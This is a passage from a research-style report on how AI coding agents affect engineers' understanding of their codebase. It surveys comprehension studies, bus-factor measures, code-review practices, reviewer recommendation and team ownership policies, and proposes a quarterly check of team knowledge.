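| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
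| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began by asking questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Developers who asked the AI for explanations scored about as well as those who had no AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able.

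The study tested people who were writing code with AI to learn a library, not people reviewing code. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. The gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups had read plenty of code, but the group without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them. Reviewers also read code without having to resolve its errors. If this explanation is right, reviewing may prepare people better to follow code than to work out why it has failed.

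### How much do people learn by accepting an agent's edits?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested what professional reviewers can remember or explain about a change after approving it. The closest study is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used a coding agent that proposed edits to their files for them to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves.

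Afterwards, the students answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained, what a particular snippet was for, and what would happen if someone changed it. Students with the agent had finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

The agent users' main work was prompting and reviewing, and their scores varied with how they handled the agent's edits.

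| What students did with the edits | Students | Comprehension score | Score on an earlier skills test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all the edits at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted the edits file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Some students did more than one of these. Those who went file by file knew their code best, but there were only seven of them, and they were also the most skilled at the start. They still scored below the average of the students who had used the chatbot. This fits the idea that close review teaches people something, but less than writing does. A reviewer at work has usually done even less than these students, who at least gave the agent its instructions.

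### Writing a quiz about the team's own code

A team needs questions about its own system, because a quiz on a library would not reveal whether anyone knows that the online shop's delivery prices depend on how it handles postcodes. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, suggests looking for the ability to predict how a system will behave with new inputs, find where a change belongs, tell essential behaviour from incidental, and reconstruct the reason for a decision. Questions about the postcode fix might include:

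| What it tests | Question |
|---|---|
| Prediction | A customer types a postcode in lower case. What does the delivery-price lookup receive? |
| Location | Where would you make the change if the courier started requiring a space in every postcode? |
| Consequences | What would stop working if someone deleted the conversion to capitals? |
| Reasons | Why does the shop convert the postcode on arrival and not at the checkout? |

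Engineers could look up some of the quiz answers, but this matters less than it seems because they can also look at the code at work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) left the code visible during its quiz but allowed only two to three minutes for four questions. That is enough time to check a detail, but not to start reading code skipped earlier.

Writing new questions every few months takes the most work, and a language model can do much of it. Balepur and colleagues had a model write questions from each student's code. To check that the wording didn't give the answers away, they gave 12 questions to two students who had not seen the code. The two scored 38%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. A team could run a similar check by giving its quiz to an engineer from another team. If the outsider does as well as the people who maintain the code, the quiz is measuring general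 skill.

Cheating is a bigger problem. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. In the third, participants scrolled back and forth between questions to work out the answers. Employees whose promotion depended on the score would have more reason to cheat than these paid participants, who had little to lose. Having everyone take a short quiz in the same room would remove most of the opportunity to cheat, and giving managers only the team's total would remove most of the motive.

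### Can people repair and change the code?

Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* describe gaps in understanding that appear when someone has to change or explain the code. Performance measures test developers in the same situation. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), for example, assesses whether developers complete a task, recover from errors, and can modify or explain AI-generated code.

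*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports the most direct comparison. Its 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with a chat model. For a third method, they saw only the description. The researchers then planted four errors in each participant's own two methods and five in a ready-made version of the third, and timed the participants as they searched for them.

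| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Correct lines wrongly marked as errors, as a share of all marks | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those in the code they produced with AI.

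Using AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute to the later search for errors, though that search also found fewer of them. But these results may not hold for real systems, because each task was a single method and the search came in the same session. In a real system, faults like the missing delivery price involve code in several places, and people have to find them months after anyone last looked at that code. Several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. One admitted to leaving "a problem for my future self" by submitting generated code as soon as the tests passed.

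Performance also depends on the quality of the code, which can hide a lack of understanding. Balepur and colleagues asked their students to add features to the finished game, such as a reset button, without the agent. The students who had used the agent understood their code less than the others but did slightly better, because they started from a better program. Once the researchers allowed for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot improved people's performance on a task in an existing codebase but not their comprehension. One participant said that the way it supplied whole functions "made me feel out of the loop".

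Records of real incidents reflect even more factors besides understanding. If an agent finds the cause of an outage in three minutes, the team's repair time improves even if no engineer understands the fault. Incidents also vary in difficulty, and a team that has four in a quarter can't see a trend in them. A planned exercise is easier to interpret. Someone plants a fault in a copy of the system, and an engineer who might be on call, but who didn't work on that code, has to find it without an agent. It still takes many exercises to detect a small change. With 35 people, the 22% difference in search speed between handwritten and AI-produced code was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), so a team of five would be very unlikely to detect a difference that small.

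Storey suggests looking for signs in everyday work, such as engineers who avoid changing certain code, newcomers who take a long time to become useful, or a change that does something its author did not expect. Unexpected behavior is the easiest of these to count and a fairly direct sign of a wrong mental model, although a team would have to rely on people to admit they were surprised.

### The bus factor, and why AI breaks it

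The *bus factor*, or truck factor, is the number of people who could leave before a project loses knowledge of too much of its code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) explains a common way to calculate it. A program uses the project's history to identify the experts on each file. It then removes the person who is an expert on the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no expert. The number of people removed is the bus factor. A 2016 study that Wheeler cites found a bus factor of one or two in about two-thirds of 133 popular open-source projects.

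To decide who is an expert, Cury and Avelino use a formula based on who changed the file and when. With the numbers rounded, it is:

score = 5.28 + 0.23 × ln(1 + lines the person added) + 0.36 if they created the file − 0.29 × ln(lines in the file) − 0.19 × ln(1 + days since their last change)

An engineer who created a 200-line file yesterday scores about 5.2. If they don't touch it for a year, the score falls to 4.2 to account for forgetting. But an engineer who committed 200 lines from an agent without reading them also scores 5.2. A colleague who spent an hour studying the file gets no credit because the formula doesn't measure reading.

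Suppose a team of five changes 100 files in a quarter, each in its own pull request, and a person "knows" a file if they wrote or read the change. If people write the code and one colleague reads each change, two people know each file. Now suppose an agent writes the code, two people read each of 40 changes, and the other 60 merge unread. Nobody knows the files in those 60 changes.

| | People write, one colleague reads | Agent writes, 60 merge unread |
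|---|---|---|
| Files that two people know | 100 | 40 |
| Files that nobody knows | 0 | 60 |
| Average number of people who know a file | 2 | 0.8 |
| Review coverage, if AI reviewers count | 100% | 100% |
| Review coverage, people only | 100% | 40% |
| Bus factor, counting recorded authors | 3 | 3 |
| Bus factor, counting everyone who wrote or read the change | 4 | 0 |

The table assumes that an AI reviews every change in the second case, that the work is spread evenly, and that the codebase has only these 100 files. In both cases, each engineer is the recorded author of 20 files, so three have to leave before more than half the files lose their author. The usual bus factor is therefore the same for both teams. When readers count too, the first team can lose three people and still have at least one person who knows each of 70 files. The second team has already lost knowledge of more than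 half its files, even with all five engineers still there.

The 60 could be less alarming than they look, because some may be tests or formatting changes, and engineers may know an earlier version of the file. A team should therefore report the figure separately for the code that matters most.

Having prompted for code, tested it and submitted it is some evidence of knowing it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, people found errors in code they had produced with AI about twice as fast as in code they had never seen, after adjusting for other differences. Wheeler therefore goes too far in arguing that AI has made all measures based on authorship invalid. Wheeler's reason is that the same record could come from someone who understands the code fully, partly or not at all, so weighting commits differently can't recover information the record no longer contains.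 The study's participants, however, had worked on a single method within the previous hour or so, and an engineer who merges a dozen agent-written pull requests in a day may have far less contact with each.

Wheeler also predicts that teams with a healthy bus factor but poor scores on tests of understanding will have trouble resolving incidents. Testing this would help settle the matter, but nobody appears to have done so. For now, exposure records are more useful for finding code that nobody knows than for confirming that somebody knows it. If nobody has written or read a file, probably nobody knows it, but a name in the record doesn't show that the person understands the file.

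### Why an approval is weak evidence of reading

A team can most easily count a change's readers by counting approvals, as in Rigby and Bird's file counts. But an approval covers the whole pull request, and the reviewers Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed sometimes read only part of it. Someone who studied two files out of ten would be counted as a reader of all ten.

In the example, suppose two people approved each of the 40 reviewed files, but each had read only half of what they approved, independently of the other. Then 10 of the files would have been read by both people, 20 by only one, and 10 by neither. The number of files that nobody knows would be 70, but a count based on approvals would still give 60.

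A question from the reviewer is better evidence, because it's hard to ask a sensible question about code without looking at it. Zhong and colleagues found that 17% of people's comments on agents' code sought to understand the change, compared with 31% for human-written code. Reviewers may be less engaged with agents' code, or they may have stopped asking because nobody can answer, so a lack of questions doesn't prove that the code went unread.

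### How much do people think they understand?

In LeadDev's November 2026 survey, which CodeRabbit sponsored, only 26% of the 377 respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. According to Kerner's report, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Evidently, people can review a change without believing they fully understand it.

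These figures warrant some caution because a company that sells AI review benefits if people worry about human review. The 26% also leaves out anyone who was only fairly confident, and engineers have never understood every detail of their colleagues' code either. The result is a reason to test people's understanding, but it doesn't measure how much they understand.

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers were almost evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed). More of them saw a decline in other kinds of learning. Half said review was now less valuable for learning new coding approaches (28% disagreed), and 62% said it felt less like an opportunity for mentoring (19% disagreed).

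The even split on the codebase doesn't show that developers understand their code as well as before. An engineer who used to learn the system by writing it, but now has agents write it, might find review more valuable because it is the main way left to learn. That engineer could disagree with the statement despite understanding the system less than before.

People can also badly misjudge their own work. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, which Wheeler describes, experienced developers were about 19% slower with AI but believed they had been about 20% faster. Storey cites a study in which people who accepted an AI's output with little scrutiny grew more confident even when the output was wrong.

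Ratings of particular code seem more accurate than these examples suggest. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, participants rated how well they understood each solution before searching it for errors. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per error found. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study also recognised that they understood less when they used the agent. But ratings are too coarse. The median in the first study was 5 out of 5 for both handwritten and AI-produced code, so a team that tracked its median rating would have seen no difference. Of the 33 people who gave ratings, 18 scored the two the same.

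### A proposal for a quarterly check

A team of five could combine one measure from each family, although nobody has tested the proposed combination. It would take roughly a working day of the team's combined time per quarter, most of it spent writing questions and preparing faults.

| Measure | How to run it | What would suggest a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Files nobody knows | List the files changed that quarter. Count a reader only if there is some sign of reading besides the approval, and never count an AI. Report critical code separately. | The share rises for two quarters in a row, especially in critical code |
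| Quiz | Each person answers 12 questions without AI, half about changes they approved and half about changes other people handled. | The team's score falls by more than about 16 percentage points |
| Repair exercise | Twice a quarter, an engineer gets 45 minutes to find a planted fault without an agent. | Engineers fail to find causes that they would once have found |
| Predicted score | Before the quiz, each person predicts their own score. | Predictions stay level while scores fall |

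The threshold for the quiz is high because the team is small. Twelve questions for each of five people gives 60 answers. If the team's true score is 70% in both quarters, its two measured scores would be within about 16 points of each other 19 times out of 20. The real margin is probably wider, because one person's answers tend to be correlated. A drop from 70% to 62% should therefore be checked again next quarter rather than prompt a change of policy. The same people should take the quiz each time, because Balepur and colleagues found that general programming skill strongly affects the scores, so one new hire could change the result.

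There are too few repair exercises for an average to be meaningful. They are more useful as case studies, because the person running one can see exactly where the engineer misunderstood the system.

The measures are more useful together. If more files go unread but the quiz score holds steady, the team may be skipping only the changes that matter least, as long as the quiz covers some of those files. If the score falls while the number of unread files stays the same, people are probably approving changes they have not read closely, and the score should drop more on the half of the quiz about changes they approved. The worst result would be a falling score while engineers' predictions of their own scores stay the same, because engineers who don't know they have lost track of the code have no reason to change it more carefully.

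## Which practices keep engineers familiar with code they did not write?

Most teams already have more code to review than they can manage, so a team whose quiz scores are falling will probably struggle to read more. It can instead try to learn more from the code it does review, choose reviewers more carefully, or learn about the code outside review. Engineers have suggested many ways to do each of these, but researchers have tested few of them, and have mostly measured speed or faults rather than understanding.

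Newman and colleagues have the best figures on which practices reviewers like. They listed 14 practices, asked roughly 640 people which ones they had used or seen others use, and had them pick the two most helpful. These six relate most directly to understanding.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
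| Give reviewers more on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Block changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Tell reviewers how the author made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% |
| Hold training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

The first two were the top choices overall. But the researchers warn that "reported helpfulness of strategies is not demonstrated effectiveness". The survey also asked about problems with code review in general, so a practice could have ranked highly because it saved reviewers time, even if nobody learned anything from it.

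The ranking also favours common practices, because people chose from the ones they had come across. Only 12% had come across training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but roughly four-fifths of that group put them in their top two, compared with about two-thirds for self-review. The comparison is rough, since someone who has seen only two practices will probably pick both, but it is a reason not to dismiss the sessions for ranking low.

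### What authors can do before review

In a self-review, the author reads the change as a reviewer would before asking anyone else to review it. If an agent wrote the code, this may be the first time a person has read it. Afterward, the author should be able to answer questions about the change, and the reviewer should have fewer obvious faults to deal with. A self-review takes the author about as long as it would take a colleague to read the change.

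However, the survey also counted self-reviews done with an AI tool. An author can have one agent check another agent's code, accept the corrections and submit the result unread. One engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed asks everyone to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, then asks the AI the same question again to check whether they did. This check can't show whether the author read anything.

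Meta has built a self-review tool that tries to direct the author's attention. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe the system, ARCTIC, which works in three steps:

1. A model infers why the developer wanted the change from their conversation with the coding agent, the change's description and any linked documents. It doesn't see the code.
2. Another model describes what the code does without seeing the description. The system compares the two accounts and gives the change a *drift score* from 0 (the code does what the developer wanted) to 100.
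3. A third component lists the few parts of the change that most need a person's attention.

If the engineer asked for lower-case postcodes and the agent also removed the check on postcode length, the drift score should rise, because nobody requested the second edit and it adds risk.

Maddila and colleagues compared successive versions of 193 changes that had started with noticeable drift. Authors who saw the drift score reduced it by 5.76 points more than authors who didn't. This is weak evidence, since authors chose whether to use the interface that showed the score, and the result is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.026, or about 0.05 two-sided). The score also measures whether the code matches the request, so an author could lower it by telling the agent to try again, without understanding the code any better.

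Meta then let authors merge some changes without a colleague reviewing them first. Nobody has attributed a defect to these changes, but the team later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The system offers this option for changes that look safe, so one would expect their rate to be lower. The number of reverted changes may be tiny, though, since only 78 authors a week were completing the self-review. Even if the rates turn out to be equal, this use of self-review removes the second reader, so the team learns less, though the author may learn more.

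Writing down the reasons for a change takes less time than reading all of it. For the postcode fix, an engineer could explain in two sentences that the shop converts postcodes to upper case on arrival because the courier's system rejects lower case, and that the delivery-price lookup relies on this. A reviewer who reads the explanation knows what to check, and a newcomer can find it two years later. Written reasons mainly reduce intent debt, but they also give people a much better start on understanding the code.

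The author has to supply the reasons for a change, because an agent may not know them. Newman and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions often leave out *why* the author made a change. Yet 47% of survey respondents said that descriptions lacking needed context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. One possible explanation is that more pull requests now have descriptions, but these often only restate what the code does.

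Watanabe and colleagues found that reviewers responded sooner to agents' pull requests when the descriptions had more structure. They point out that the kind of project or the difficulty of the task could explain this. A quick response also doesn't show that the reviewer understood the change.

Documentation needs upkeep too. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that agents sometimes treat old decisions recorded there as strict rules, although nobody intended them that way. Recording the reason for each decision should help, because an engineer can then see when the decision no longer applies.

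Limiting the size of pull requests has the best experimental evidence of these practices, but that evidence is less favourable than the practice's reputation. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues had 28 developers and students review a refactoring and a new feature in a small Java game. Half received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. Those with separate pull requests reported fewer false problems and looked up more of the surrounding code, but they didn't find more defects or understand the reasons for the changes any better.

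With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The game has only about 3,000 lines, and splitting changes may help more in a system too big for one person to remember in full. In an earlier study that di Biase and colleagues describe, students did review tasks better when changes were separated, and took about the same time. It seems sensible for a team to separate unrelated changes, since false alarms waste time, but it shouldn't count on this to improve understanding. A strict line limit could even make code harder to understand if an agent meets it by splitting one idea into five pieces that don't make sense on their own.

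### When an explanation helps people read the code

During review, the simplest practice is to ask the author to explain the change. Reviewers seem to want this more when an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found this for all eight kinds of change, with no sign that it depended on a reviewer's experience. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which appears to use the same survey of 239 practitioners, reports that reviewers of AI-written changes gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations, so they seem to treat an explanation as a starting point rather than proof. They also valued a clear statement of who owned the change.

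When authors explain a change to a reviewer, they can find out whether they understand it well enough to describe it, and the reviewer can learn the reasons from someone who should know them. But asking for the explanation in writing makes it easy for the author to paste in an LLM's answer. One senior developer told Newman and colleagues that review no longer felt like teaching because "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs".

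A short conversation is harder to delegate, especially if the reviewer asks for a prediction, such as what would happen to the delivery price if a particular line were deleted. Spending five minutes on each of 80 changes a week would take two people more than 13 hours in total, so a team would have to save these conversations for important code. No experiment seems to have tested whether either person remembers more about the code afterwards.

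Newman and colleagues asked 996 people how they use AI for code review. The most common use was to understand the pull request and guide their reading (79%), ahead of discussing and refining comments (67%). Interviewees asked for summaries, line-by-line walkthroughs, or explanations of how the parts of a change fit together. They did this more often when the change was large or the code was unfamiliar, which is also when they were least able to notice a mistake in the explanation.

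Large changes are hard to follow partly because review tools usually list files alphabetically. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 37.7% of reviewers reported difficulty judging the overall effect of a change that spans several files. One reviewer described jumping between files to check whether the edits matched.

Appajodu and Boyapati write in *Scaling Code Reviews* that Salesforce's code volume had grown by about 30%, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Time spent reviewing the largest pull requests had levelled off or fallen, which they took as a sign that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with them. Salesforce tries to solve this by regrouping the changes in a pull request.

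The company's system, Prizm, first divides the change without splitting any function or module. It sorts the pieces into broad concepts, then merges related groups based on their dependencies, shared files and similarity of purpose. Suppose an agent's pull request moves the postcode conversion to a new address module and also tidies the shop's logging. Prizm might put the address module, the checkout page, the delivery-price lookup and their tests in one group, and the logging in another. Prizm also adds relevant background, such as the original task and past defects, and shows the reasoning behind any problem it flags so the reviewer can check it.

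The full analysis takes up to five minutes for a large change, but it starts in the background as soon as the pull request opens. Appajodu and Boyapati report no measurements of what reviewers understood or found as a result. The closest test is di Biase and colleagues' experiment, in which separating two concepts did not improve understanding. Prizm also brings related code together, so its benefit could be larger, but this still needs testing.

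Whether any of these explanations helps depends on what the reviewer does next. Compare two walkthroughs of the first version of the postcode fix:

- "This change makes the checkout page accept lower-case postcodes by converting them to capitals before the check. A new test confirms the behaviour."
- "Start where the page receives the postcode. Two pieces of code then use it: the check, which this change edits, and the delivery-price lookup, which it does not. See which form of the postcode reaches each one."

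Both are accurate. A reviewer could read the first and approve the change without opening the code, and would miss the bug. The second is useful only to someone who opens the code. It makes the code easier to read but leaves them to work out the answer.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an explanation agent closer to the second kind. Each answer would link to the exact lines that support it, and the agent would search more widely when asked whether the code works than when asked how tidy it is. This is only a design, and engineers might not open the links.

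A walkthrough that sends people to the code can still send them to the wrong part. In an offline test on changes with a real defect, ARCTIC's top five places to inspect included the defect's location for only about 10% of the changes. Maddila and colleagues note that this was roughly three times as good as Meta's existing AI reviewer. But an author who read only those places would usually have missed the defect and learned little about the rest of the change.

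A reviewer can reduce this risk by reading the description, writing down what they expect the code to do, and looking at the code before asking the AI for a walkthrough. The AI then fills gaps in an understanding the reviewer has already begun to build. This takes longer and may be impractical for a 1,000-line change in unfamiliar code. In that case, the reviewer might ask for an overview first, then read at least one path through the code from start to finish. These are reasonable inferences from how reviewers build understanding, but nobody has run an experiment comparing reading the code first with asking the AI first.

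### Choosing reviewers so that knowledge spreads

Most teams ask someone who already knows the code to review a change. That person finds more faults in less time, but has the least to learn. If they review every change to the checkout page for three years and then resign, the team loses most of what it knew about that page.

Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, looked for a way of choosing reviewers that avoids this. They judged each method by three measures. *Expertise* is how well the reviewers know the files in a change, and *core workload* is how much reviewing falls on the project's core team. *Files at risk* are files that at most one current developer knows, so the project could lose knowledge of them when people leave.

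Suppose a change touches four files. One engineer knows all four, a second knows two, and a third knows none.

- Choosing by ownership selects the first engineer. The review is expert, but nobody learns a new file.
- Choosing purely for learning selects the third. One more person gets to know four files, but the reviewer knows nothing about the code.
- Mirsaeedi and Rigby's recommender, Sofia, first checks whether any of the files is at risk. If none is, it suggests an expert. Otherwise it looks for someone who would learn from the change and is likely to stay, which could well be the second engineer.

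The documentation for Sofia calls such people *learners*. They aren't experts, but they know enough to give useful feedback.

Mirsaeedi and Rigby tested these methods by simulation, using past review records to work out who would have known which files if a recommender had chosen the reviewers. Choosing by file ownership increased the risk of losing knowledge by up to 65%. A method that considered only learning and who was likely to stay cut the number of files at risk by 29%, but it also lowered reviewers' expertise by 26%, which the researchers considered unacceptable. Sofia cut files at risk by nearly as much, 28%, because it used learners only where the team needed them. It also raised expertise by 6% and increased the core team's workload by only 0.09%.

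A later simulation, *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer* (2026), keeps the original reviewers and adds one more to changes that involve files at risk. Adding a reviewer to all such changes, which were 16.6% of pull requests, cut the risk by 82%. A more selective method added one to only 1.9% of pull requests and cut the number of files at risk by 42%. For a team that merges 200 changes a week, that is about 4 extra reviews instead of 33. At half an hour each, the selective method would take the whole team about two hours a week, making it one of the least time-consuming practices here.

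Both simulations assume that reviewers learn the files they review, a weakness they share with Rigby and Bird's file counts. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it would improve the figures but learn nothing. Agent-written code adds another problem, because the recorded author may not know the file either. To deal with this, a team could give the recommender a stricter list of files at risk, such as those that nobody has written by hand or visibly read.

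*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials at Meta, where code authors choose reviewers from a list of suggestions. One trial, with 28,000 authors, moved less busy people up the list. Authors chose them if they had reasonable expertise, but otherwise looked further down for someone more experienced. This is another reason for caution about suggesting reviewers so that they can learn the code, since authors would probably pass over them too.

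So a team that wants learners to review code may have to assign them, and should do so in addition to the expert, not instead. Another of the Meta trials suggests that direct assignment works. When an author had named only a team, the system picked one of the three most suitable people at random, and changes spent 11.6% less time in review with no sign that reviewers rushed. None of the reported outcomes measured whether knowledge spread. Rigby and colleagues warn that results from historical data can differ from live ones, and the results for Sofia and the extra reviewers all come from historical data.

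Busy reviewers, by contrast, tend to narrow the part of the codebase they review. About 30% of those Newman and colleagues asked had done so, and they rated this almost as helpful as setting aside more time. It surely makes each review easier, but if everyone does it, fewer people will know each file.

### Rules that make someone answerable

The Claude Code team at Anthropic relies heavily on ownership. According to O'Reilly, the engineer who submits a pull request is responsible for it from start to finish, including any bugs that appear after release, and doesn't depend on colleagues to catch mistakes. This gives engineers a good reason to understand a change before they ship it. Cat Wu says that without this ownership, junior engineers could submit a stream of agent-written changes and leave senior engineers "drowning" in code that nobody may have tested properly.

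According to O'Reilly, the team also expects engineers to understand every line their agents write, but only "for now". The ownership rule still appears in Wang's October 2026 account. It is less clear whether the team still expects engineers to understand every line, because its later accounts emphasize this much less than saving review time.

Ownership also gives people a reason to learn the code only if they have to repair it themselves. Wu once introduced a small bug and set out to fix it, but Wu's Claude found that a colleague's Claude had already done so. The colleague had scheduled it to look for complaints that had gone unanswered for a day and open a pull request for each. Users got a quick fix, but Wu didn't need to learn anything from the bug. The ownership rule also does little for anyone except the author, since reviewers on the team mostly skim, so the team loses the author's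 knowledge of the code when the author leaves.

Open-source projects can't make contributors stay to repair their code, so some ask them to understand it when they submit it. LLVM, which builds compilers and related tools, allows contributors to use any AI tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking others to. They must also label contributions that contain a lot of AI-generated material and "be able to answer questions about their work during review". The policy strongly recommends that they write the description of a change themselves, to make sure they have reviewed and understood it. The documentation for LLVM version 23.1.0 has the same wording.

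The policy protects learning most directly by banning the use of AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue". Maintainers set aside these small, non-urgent tasks so that newcomers can get to know the code. An agent could finish one in minutes, but the project would lose a chance to train somebody in exchange for a minor fix. A company could do the same by reserving a few suitable tasks for new engineers to do by hand, though the fixes would take longer.

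LLVM also bans agents that act in its spaces without a person's approval, and AI reviewers that publish comments nobody has checked. A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy can ask the contributor to explain why it deserves a review.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the policy works. A maintainer can't see whether a contributor has read the code, and the contributor can use an AI to answer questions about it. But the policy gives maintainers grounds to refuse a change whose author can't explain it. Unlike the Claude Code team's rule, it also relies on another person to review the change closely.

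### Should a team learn its code through review at all?

Brian Houck of DX, a company that studies developer productivity, argues for code review in *What are code reviews even for?* (August 2026), written for the newsletter Engineering Enablement. Houck accepts that people can't read everything, and approves of systems such as Meta's RADAR if they reserve human attention for the changes that need it. Each decision to skip a review saves a little time and looks reasonable, but Houck worries that as teams automate more, these decisions could together remove one of the main ways one engineer's mental model becomes the team's.

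Houck also blames teams for part of their review load. In a 2016 study of 911 developers at Microsoft, long before coding agents, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of a change. Houck therefore wants teams to start by keeping changes small, explaining them properly and protecting time for reviewers. After that, Houck wants them to use AI to inform human judgement rather than replace it, and to check whether junior engineers are learning and architectural knowledge is spreading.

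Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, agrees that teams are losing their understanding, but doubts that reviewing every pull request is a good defence. Rachel Laycock is chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, and asks why a team should wait until someone has finished the code before discussing whether it was the right code. Each purpose of review has an earlier substitute:

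| What a team wants from review | Laycock's alternative |
|---|---|
| Considering other solutions | Discuss them before anyone builds one |
| Passing on knowledge and teaching juniors | Pair programming, in which two people work through a task together |
| Shared ownership | Pairing, or *mob programming*, in which a group works on one task together |
| A consistent architecture | Design sessions, plus automated tests that enforce the main design rules |
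| Catching routine faults | Automated checks |

People would then review code only in exceptional cases, such as a major architectural change, a sensitive security boundary, an unfamiliar part of a critical system, or anything the team feels unsure about. Laycock writes, "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs".

Laycock is probably right about teaching. A reviewer sees the finished code but not the options that the author rejected, and Bacchelli and Bird found that, even before AI, review comments seldom pointed authors to something they could learn from. Design sessions would also restore discussion that teams are losing, since 44% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said authors now discuss designs with them less in advance.

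But a design session can only cover what the team intends to build. In the postcode example, a team could agree that the shop converts every postcode on arrival, and an agent could still put the conversion after the delivery-price lookup. A test of the design rule would catch that, but without one, somebody has to read the code. Review by exception also depends on the team knowing which parts of its system are unfamiliar. If nobody reads ordinary changes, more of the system becomes unfamiliar each month, and the list of exceptions will probably grow until the team has a full review queue again.

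Houck's position also has a gap, because small, well-explained changes make each review better but don't reduce the total amount of code. A tired reviewer can also approve a small change unread as easily as a large one. Neither essay presents a test of whether its approach keeps a team familiar with its code, so the choice between them depends on argument and experience.

The choice of practice may depend largely on how much time each one takes. Pairing takes a second engineer for the whole task, while a review might take half an hour. Pairing makes sense for the hardest work and for teaching newcomers, but not for all 200 changes a week. Group sessions take much less time. *Should humans still review all your code?* (Holkeri, 2026) lists several ideas from a Thoughtworks retreat, including a weekly architecture retrospective and AI tools that produce an overview of the system on demand.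 A weekly one-hour session for a team of five takes five engineer-hours, an eighth of the 40 they might spend on review.

Such a session would probably teach more if the engineers did some of the work themselves. They could draw from memory how an order gets from the checkout page to the courier, then open the code and correct the drawing. If they started with an AI's overview, they might all agree with it and never discover what they had forgotten. Holkeri, whose company sells software for tracking engineering work, doubts whether any of these ideas can replace what engineers slowly learn by reading one another's code.

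A third position is to keep review but change what people discuss in it. Edward Yang, in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (December 2025), draws on experience of submitting and reviewing AI-assisted changes to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Language models often add needless checks, such as testing a value's type when the rest of the system already guarantees it. An AI could remove these checks, but Yang still comments on them because the person in charge of the AI either didn't read the code or doesn't know about the guarantee, and the review is a chance to put that right.

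In the online shop, an agent might add code that converts the postcode to capitals a second time, just before the delivery-price lookup. This does no harm, and an AI reviewer might even approve of the extra safety, but an author who leaves it in evidently doesn't know that the shop already converts postcodes when they arrive. Once a reviewer explains this, the author can spot the same mistake in the next ten changes without help.

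This means more work for authors, who have to fix mechanical problems before anyone else sees the change, and explain how the new code works and what a reader needs to know about the old code. If Edward Yang finds an agent's solution hard to understand, he has the agent try again until the change is obviously correct. Rewriting code to make it easier to read takes much less effort with agents than it used to.

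Yang's reason for these practices is that language models have no memory of a system from one run to the next, so the team has to maintain a shared vision of what the system should do. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md now give agents some of that memory, but somebody still has to know what belongs in the file and notice when it is no longer true.
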